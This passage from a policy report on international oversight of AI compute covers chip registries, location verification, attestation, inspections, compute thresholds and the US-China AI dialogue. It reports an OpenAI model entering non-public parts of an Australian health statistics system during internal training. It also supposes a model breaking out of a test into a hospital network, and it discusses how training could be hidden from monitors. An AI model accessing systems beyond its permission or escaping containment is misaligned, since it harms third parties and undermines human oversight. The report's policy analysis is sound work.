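Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of this kind, but no international one exists. The November rule created a small part of one. Companies that use its exemption to send advanced chips to American-owned buyers in the five high-risk countries must file monthly reports with BIS. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports list the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its performance,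 the quantity and the date. They cover sales rather than individual chips, so they don't show what happens to the chips after delivery.

Foundries already collect some of the information a registry would need. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for companies that make or package advanced chips. Under the November rule, these companies must check both where a chip's designer is located and where its ultimate parent company is headquartered.

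An international registry would also need production figures that companies in Taiwan and South Korea may regard as trade secrets. Owners would have to declare millions of chips already in use, and some could leave chips out. New chips would be easier to track because officials could register them before anyone could hide them.

#### Location verification

A registry records where a chip should be, and location verification can test whether it is there. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures how long the reply takes.

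Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the server contacts it, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. For a server in Kuala Lumpur, that would rule out China. A slower reply proves much less, because the chip might be far away or the connection might be congested. The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret, since another device could otherwise answer in its place.

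Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Transformer, and Nvidia already sells chips that work with a similar commercial system. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

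Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, or only about 0.5% of the chips in Epoch AI's count. Nvidia also plans to inspect chips at customers' sites after delivery, but it has not said how it will penalise customers who refuse. The data go to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the company has given no timetable for the new requirement, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). During an audit, customers can use the results to show BIS where their chips are, but a host government has no automatic right to see them.

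The Chip Security Act would make some of this a legal duty. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or check the inventory of advanced chips sent abroad, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. By 4 December 2026, the relevant congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill in the annual defence package, but Congress had not yet passed it.

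The Chip Security Act may not make location signals compulsory. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also have accepted regular on-site audits, or certificates from American companies that keep secure control of their chips. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 did not require chipmakers to install tracking technology or remote off switches, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version also let existing security practices count toward compliance and allowed the commerce secretary to waive some requirements. These options would make the law cheaper to follow, but the evidence governments receive would be less consistent across companies.

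#### Customer checks by cloud firms

A chip can stay in the right building while a barred company uses it over the internet. The November rule tries to prevent this through several checks on the data centre's customers:

1. The chip supplier asks a foreign data centre what it knows about its customers, including who owns them directly and indirectly.
2. The supplier looks for Chinese and other restricted companies behind intermediaries. These include companies for which a customer trains models.
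3. It adds up the computing power that restricted companies would get, and needs a licence if it knows that the total will exceed the rule's limit.

"Knowledge" here includes awareness that something is highly likely, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data centre that later takes on a restricted customer needs its own authorisation, so companies have to keep checking customers after the chips arrive.

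The checks are meant to keep computing power from certain countries and companies, not to find risky models. A French or American developer could rent 161,000 chips for a dangerous project without needing a licence under this part of the rule. A group of states could ask cloud firms to record the size and purpose of large jobs as well as the customer's nationality, but the November rule doesn't require this in ordinary cases.

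The legal basis for regulating remote access may become firmer. Courts could still reject BIS's claim to authority over it, but the AI Overwatch Act, in the same defence package, contains provisions on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. The White House helped to add those provisions, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

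#### Reporting above a compute threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold.

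The Commission uses the threshold to decide which models to examine, but crossing it doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Developers also count their own operations. Sastry and colleagues suggested that both developers and cloud firms could report large training runs, so that a government could compare the two reports. If a developer declared 9 × 10²⁴ operations and the cloud firm's records implied 3 × 10²⁵, officials would know to ask about the difference.

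Such comparisons across borders need common rules on what counts as training. Governments would also have to exchange the reports, since a developer in one country can rent chips located in a second from a company based in a third. A 2023 executive order created a similar federal duty in the United States, requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

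#### Workload attestation

Attestation is a way to check a claim about a computer without relying only on its owner's word. In the simplest version, a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about its identity and configuration, and an outsider verifies the signature. Fleet Intelligence can do this on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to TecnoAndroid.

Proving what work the chips have done is harder. A developer could save copies of its model at intervals during training and record the data and settings used in each interval. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the training for those intervals and compare their results with the saved copies. A mismatch would suggest the chips had not done the work the developer declared. Repeating just 1% of the 5 × 10²⁶ operations in the example would take about 1,600 H100s for 90 days, so this check would need a fairly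 large data centre.

The check would also expose code and training data that companies want to keep private. Researchers are working on methods that would confirm a declaration without revealing the material behind it, but governments can't yet rely on them for a whole frontier training run. Older chips may also lack the necessary security features. Inspectors could try to verify those chips from outside by measuring power use and network traffic, though Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether this would work in every case.

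#### Site inspection

Inspectors can check things that remote tools miss, such as whether someone has removed chips from a server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, proposes that states jointly monitor the entrances to data centres so that nobody can take chips in or out unnoticed. International inspectors could also install their own cameras to watch the chips. Scher and Thiergart consider entrance monitoring highly feasible and think states could prepare it in less than two years. They point to START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that provided for similar monitoring.

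States might not agree to inspections even if the technology is ready, because they would have to admit foreign inspectors to commercially sensitive sites, some of which may also do military work. A state could limit inspectors to the entrances, where they could count chips without seeing models or customer data. That would help confirm a chip registry but reveal little about training.

Inspectors also need to know which buildings to visit. Most of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten studied focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones. Employees could help find them. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines collected as a result of their tips about illegal chip exports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would reward reports of smuggling, so states would need a wider scheme to learn about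 undeclared training on legally bought chips.

### Why compute thresholds weaken

A fixed threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose better algorithms cut the necessary computing by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 161,000 chips to train today would take about 54,000 after one year, 18,000 after two and 6,000 after three. By the third year, the training run would fit in a data centre too small for satellites to find reliably. It would still use about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold, but a year later the number of operations would fall below that threshold.

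Spreading one training run over several sites also makes it harder to detect. Developers usually keep the chips in one place, but training methods that need less communication between chips would let them use smaller, separate sites. The American rule treats linked data centres as one for this reason. Officials still have to know that the sites are linked, and if the sites are in different countries, each host government may have information about only part of the run.

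Developers also spend more computing power on running models after training, and a training threshold doesn't count that use. A model that uses 100 billion parameters, or weights, needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. At the rate in the example, a chip would produce a 1,000-token answer in half a second. If the model first worked through 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the chip would need another 50 seconds. The extra reasoning can produce a much better answer without changing the model's training total.

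A limit on capacity, like the one in the American rule, covers both training and running models. But capacity is harder to use as a sign of risk, because a company may need thousands of chips just to serve a harmless model to many customers. Copies of a model can also work on separate tasks in separate data centres, with little need to exchange data.

Governments could lower their thresholds to keep up, but they would then have to watch many more sites. Researchers estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Lower thresholds would also conflict with the advice of Sastry and colleagues, who recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy.

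The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. But the Commission first has to learn about the model, and a developer that stays below the threshold normally has no duty to notify it of the training run.

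## Whether overlapping arrangements strengthen or fragment oversight

Oversight is the ability of public authorities to know what AI developers do, set conditions and enforce them. In late 2026 a developer may answer to the US Commerce Department for its chips, to the European Commission for its models and to a Gulf government for its data centre. One authority can oversee what another misses, but they can also give contradictory orders or each assume that another is monitoring the developer.

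### Five tests

Five questions help to judge what an arrangement between governments adds:

- **Coverage:** Does it reach the developers that train frontier models, and the chips they use?
- **Consistency:** Do the same rules apply to the same conduct in every participating state?
- **Information:** Do authorities in one state learn what those in another have found out?
- **Enforcement:** Can anyone punish or stop a breach?
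- **Independence:** Is the body that checks separate from the one that pays or profits?

| Test | EuroHPC gigafactories | Pax Silica | Gulf agreements | Coordinated export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Users of up to seven planned sites | Supply chains of 25 signatories; no duties for developers | Chips and users at licensed sites | Advanced chips and tools, except those China makes itself |
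| Consistency | High: one set of specifications | Low: each state keeps its own rules | Evidence missing: most terms are unpublished | Medium: similar lists, separate licences |
| Information | Funders see types of users, not training runs | Evidence missing: the working groups are only planned | Some reporting to Washington; evidence missing on what other states see | Sales reports go to BIS, the US export-control agency; evidence missing on what allies see |
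| Enforcement | Funders can refuse some users and owners | None | The United States can refuse more chips | Fines, prison and loss of supply |
| Independence | Low: funders supervise the sites they pay for | Low: the State Department promotes the coalition and selects its projects | Low: both governments gain if the sites grow | Medium: BIS buys no chips, but its parent department promotes their export |

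Export controls have by far the strongest penalties, and EuroHPC has the most uniform rules. None of the four is very independent. BIS is part of the Commerce Department, which also awards chip grants and runs the programme that sells American AI systems abroad. The US government takes a quarter of the proceeds when Nvidia sells advanced chips to China. These ties don't prove that BIS is lenient, and its November 2026 rule on remote access made business harder for American chip companies. But the commerce secretary has to weigh promoting sales against restricting them.

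The overlap is greatest in Abu Dhabi. The UAE-US AI Campus operates under American chip licences, and the UAE has also signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is meant to help stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Of the two, only the licences carry penalties. The UAE's national security adviser also controls G42, so he would be overseeing his own company.

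### Where chips go and what developers do with them

Most joint action since 2022 has concerned where chips and chipmaking tools end up. Export-control officers want to know whether a barred Chinese company is using a processor, while safety regulators want to know whether a developer tested its model before release, how well it protects the model from theft and what has gone wrong in use. The two jobs require different evidence and usually different staff.

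During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Even a perfect register of OpenAI's chips would not have revealed the intrusion. Australia is a founding member of Pax Silica, but the coalition's declarations give it no right to be notified of such incidents by the United States or OpenAI.

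Chip records still help regulators identify which companies to question, but someone must also have the power to question them. None of the four arrangements in the table requires developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The EU's AI Act does, but it is EU law, not an agreement with the countries where most frontier developers are based.

### What joint arrangements could add

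Shared definitions would be the easiest improvement. A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds the EU's threshold but not California's, which is ten times higher. The two authorities could keep different thresholds and still compare reports if they counted operations in the same way. Pax Silica's participants have not yet agreed on shared definitions. The San Francisco Declaration has ten signatories, and a footnote in the version reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) explains that for some participants "super intelligence" refers to "artificial intelligence".

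Joint rules can also reduce the number of places where no rules apply. The American rule on remote access already does this for Chinese companies that rent chips, because it applies to data centres anywhere. A group of states could do the same for large training runs if every member required cloud firms to report them. A developer could then not avoid having a run reported by choosing one member's data centres over another's.

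Few governments employ people who can test a frontier model, so states could pool their inspectors. The British and American AI safety institutes did this on a small scale in 2024, when they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Anthropic took part voluntarily, and neither institute could have blocked the release. The AI Act gives part of this work a firmer basis by letting the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed an arrangement to protect it. Australia, for example, could seek such an arrangement to learn what the Commission knows about incidents like the one at Medicare.

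The most powerful option is to supply chips only to buyers who accept safety duties. Nuclear exporters set a precedent in 1992, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to supply other countries only if they accepted international inspection of all their nuclear material. American chip export licences already contain conditions on security and customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues them, could also require buyers to test models and report incidents.

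However, such a condition would miss the most important developers, because American companies don't need an export licence for chips they use at home. A Saudi start-up would have to test its models to get chips, while an American developer with far more of them would not. To avoid this, the United States would have to place the same duties on its own developers by law.

### What research on overlapping institutions suggests

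Political scientists call a group of overlapping institutions with no clear hierarchy a regime complex. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 in a study of the rules on plant genetic resources, where agreements on farming, trade and conservation all applied.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of other international regimes to examine whether AI should have a single international body rather than several. A central body would carry more political weight and spare governments the cost of following many forums, which matters most to poor countries. But such bodies are slow to set up and hard to change. States also tend to face a choice between strict rules and wide membership, because strict rules deter governments from joining.

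They concluded that whether a central body would be better than separate institutions depends on its design, and that a badly designed body that could not be replaced might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist for some time, and advised governments to watch whether the separate institutions begin to organise themselves.

Other researchers are more sceptical of centralisation. Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in 2011 that loosely linked institutions had advantages in climate policy, because governments could adapt them to different problems and change them as knowledge improved. Huw Roberts and colleagues made a similar case for AI in *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward* (2024). They think that rivalry between states makes a strong central body unlikely, and that governments should therefore strengthen and coordinate existing institutions.

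That advice works only if the existing institutions have powers worth coordinating. Export controls show signs of self-organisation, as Western states have adopted similarly worded controls on items that Russia had blocked in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Nothing comparable has happened in the supervision of developers. Even if Pax Silica and EuroHPC coordinated more closely, neither would have a duty to test models.

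### How overlap can weaken oversight

Developers and governments can pick the institution or country that suits them best, which is called forum shopping. A developer might train its model in a country that has no rules on training. The AI Act limits the benefit because it covers models sold in the EU wherever they were trained, and few companies would give up a market of about 450 million people. It does much less about a model that a developer outside the EU keeps for its own use, as OpenAI's incident during internal training illustrates.

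A government that dislikes the AI Act can do the same by pressing its case in Pax Silica's proposed working group on "pro-innovation policy frameworks", where safety regulators may not be present. Forum shopping doesn't always lower standards, though. In the 1980s the United States and its allies moved negotiations on intellectual property from a specialised UN agency into world trade talks. The resulting 1994 agreement allowed trade sanctions for breaches, which made the rules easier to enforce, although developing countries objected to their content.

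Public funding can make a supervisor reluctant to enforce the rules. If the largest commercial customer at a gigafactory broke a safety rule, suspending that customer could leave the private consortium unable to repay its loans, because governments are likely to cover only about 30% of the running and replacement costs of the seven sites. The officials who supervise the site also promised voters that it would succeed. The AI Act gives enforcement to a separate AI Office, but that office sits in the same Commission department that promotes gigafactories. There is no gigafactory to supervise yet, so nobody can say whether these pressures will affect enforcement.

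Rival blocs create another problem for companies that operate in both. Heidlage and Kolluru predicted in December 2025 that the growing technological divide between China and the Pax Silica members would increase regulatory fragmentation, and that members would get some relief from export controls. The second prediction has held up poorly, given how the November rule treated Singapore and Israel.

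### The EU as a hard case

The EU belongs to Pax Silica and enforces the coalition's strictest general law on AI models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order a developer to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, says governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. But this difference in outlook doesn't by itself give anyone contradictory duties. The table separates four situations.

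| Situation | Demands on the company | Kind of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission fines an American developer | The AI Act requires payment; coalition partners may object | Policy |
| The Commission demands access to a model that Washington has closed to foreigners | The AI Act requires access; an American order forbids it | Law, if the model is on the EU market |
| A chip supplier asks a gigafactory who owns its customers | The EU contract protects operational data from foreign law; without an answer, the supplier may be unable to ship | Contract against supply |
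| A company refuses a Chinese customer because of American controls | American law requires the refusal; Chinese rules may punish it | Law |

In the first situation, the company's only legal duty is to pay the fine. Pax Silica's texts aren't legally binding, so they can't cancel it. The United States could still put pressure on the Commission. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory, and the EU's gigafactories will probably start with American chips. The Commission can choose whom to investigate and how large a fine to set, so a policy dispute could weaken enforcement even if the law stayed the same.

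The second situation became conceivable in June 2026, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic bar all foreigners, even those living in the United States, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as The National reported. Read literally, the order also applied to the European Commission's testers. If such an order covered a model already on sale in the EU, the developer would have to break either the American order or a European demand for access, unless it withdrew the model from Europe. After a withdrawal, the Commission would lose most of its power over the model, but Europeans could still be harmed if someone stole it and used it in cyberattacks.

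The government that issued this order calls for light regulation. Helberg defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced models, so that partners would not come under attack in unintended ways. The United States thus requires little of developers for the public's benefit but strictly limits which foreigners get access. European officials, who also want to prevent theft and cyberattacks, could find common ground with Washington on these limits, but they would first need an exception for allied regulators.

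The third conflict is milder because no law compels a European operator to answer the supplier's questions, though an operator that refuses may not get the chips. EuroHPC could prevent the problem by stating in its contracts which customer details an operator may disclose.

The EU's membership of Pax Silica does not legally conflict with the AI Act. American security orders could create a conflict, and Chinese rules do create one for companies that trade with both the United States and China. EU and American officials met in Brussels for the first round of their dialogue on China since September 2024 and discussed economic security, according to El Balad's *عقد الاجتماع الثامن للحوار الأمريكي الأوروبي حول الصين في بروكسل*. The published summary of the meeting doesn't mention the supervision of AI developers.

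### How China has responded

China's state media treat the coalition as a blockade. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* called the ten signatories an "exclusive small circle" and argued that excluding China would raise costs and deprive the signatories' companies of customers. ASML's large sales in China partly support the point about customers. The newspaper didn't mention that China also uses export licences for minerals to pressure others.

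The legal response matters more to companies. On 30 November 2026 three US government bodies warned that some Chinese regulations could expose companies to asset seizure if they obey American sanctions or export controls, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Companies could also be at risk if they check their supply chains, as the American chip rule requires, or look for other suppliers. China might also stop some of their managers from entering or leaving the country.

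China's commerce ministry rejected the warning a day later. According to 蕭, in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*, it called the new rules defensive, said they targeted no particular country and blamed the risk to business on American measures, including the limits on remote access to computing power. How often China will use the seizure powers is still unknown. Even if they go unused, the powers may discourage suppliers from asking Chinese customers about their ownership, and officials would then learn less about where chips are.

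China has also dealt directly with members of the coalition. In a joint statement in Beijing, the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers supported international rules on the military use of AI and promised to keep talking about export controls, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The Dutch minister, Tom Berendsen, said that his country makes its own decisions on export controls. The Netherlands had signed the Pax Silica Declaration only months earlier, so members can still make their own arrangements with China.

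The main institution China has put forward is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. Chinese officials said its purpose was to share the benefits of AI with developing countries and align national rules and technical standards. It has since gained members, including two Pax Silica signatories. The original proposal included no power to inspect developers, and it is unclear what budget or staff the organisation has or whether it has agreed on any rules. On present evidence, it competes with Pax Silica for partners more than it competes with the AI Act as a system of supervision.

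China says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated this in September 2026 when a journalist asked whether talks with the United States would be enough, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The UN includes nearly every country, but its scientific panel on AI and its yearly governance dialogue, both created in 2025, can only advise and discuss, so China and the United States would risk little by accepting them.

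### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, which have the most important AI developers, now have their own channel for discussing AI. At trade talks in New York on 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Chip export controls were not on the agenda, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counts these talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue.

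A few days later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical. The White House called the forum a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council an AI dialogue.

Bessent has since described a broader agenda than China has. In November he said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes points out that China's public summary mentioned risks and benefits only in general terms. Neither side has said who will staff the incident channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what a government should do when it receives an alert.

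An alert channel between the United States and China depends on both sides agreeing in advance which incidents to report. Suppose an American model breaks out of a test and enters a Chinese hospital's network, much as OpenAI's model entered the Australian system. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion coming from American servers. If both sides had agreed to report any uncontrolled access to a foreign network, the United States could explain the incident within hours. Without that agreement, American officials might spend days deciding whether it was serious enough to report. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that a government could mistake a technical event for an attack. The channel also needs domestic reporting duties, because an alert depends on the developer first telling its own government.

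Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Other governments therefore have only Bessent's account of it.

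Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round of the dialogue, and the next was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the November meeting took place. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

Running the dialogue within the trade talks gives it senior leaders and frequent meetings, but also exposes it to trade disputes. The current trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Leaving out export controls made the talks easier to start, but it also means the United States isn't offering China better access to chips in return for safety commitments.

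Trump's position leaves room for a modest agreement. He told Fox News that he and Xi both want reasonable AI rules for safety, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*, while VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The two statements are compatible if each country writes its own rules and they exchange only test methods and alerts. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri makes the more ambitious proposal that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

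### Rival supply chains and the prospects for wider agreement

Some people fear that if supply chains separate, no single supplier or government will have leverage over everyone. As long as China needs foreign chips and tools, suppliers can attach conditions to them. Once Chinese companies can buy equivalents at home, threatening to withhold supplies will have little effect. A developer that one bloc refuses to supply could then turn to the other.

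Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200s it may buy because it was trying to build its own chip industry, and that it was probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States can gain little by threatening to stop H200 sales. China would presumably still want better chips and extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which may give the United States leverage for several years. The United States could use that leverage to obtain safety commitments only if it were prepared to relax a control in exchange, and American leaders have treated the best chips as too important to trade.

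The opposing view is that broad agreements have to begin with a few willing states. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the theoretical case in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). Cooperation can stay deeper as a group grows if the keenest countries write strict rules first and admit others gradually, because reluctant countries weaken the rules when they help to write them at the start. A small group could also work out how to count compute or inspect a data centre before asking China to accept the method.

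The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew in this way, from seven countries in 1975 to 48. But its founders, including the Soviet Union, shared the aim of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they disagreed about almost everything else. Pax Silica's members, by contrast, are mostly friendly to the United States and want to depend less on China, but they disagree about whether to regulate AI developers at all. Nuclear suppliers could also rely on inspections by a separate body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has no equivalent for AI.

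The coalition could adopt safety duties without China, which by one estimate has about 15% of the world's AI compute. The other countries could place conditions on most of the remaining 85%, but they have not done so, partly because of the rivalry with China. Bessent calls the lead of American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and a government that believes this will hesitate to slow its own developers. A small group can therefore prepare a wider agreement only if its members first accept some duties themselves. Incident alerts require much less cooperation, because two countries with entirely separate chips can still warn each other when a model gets out of control.
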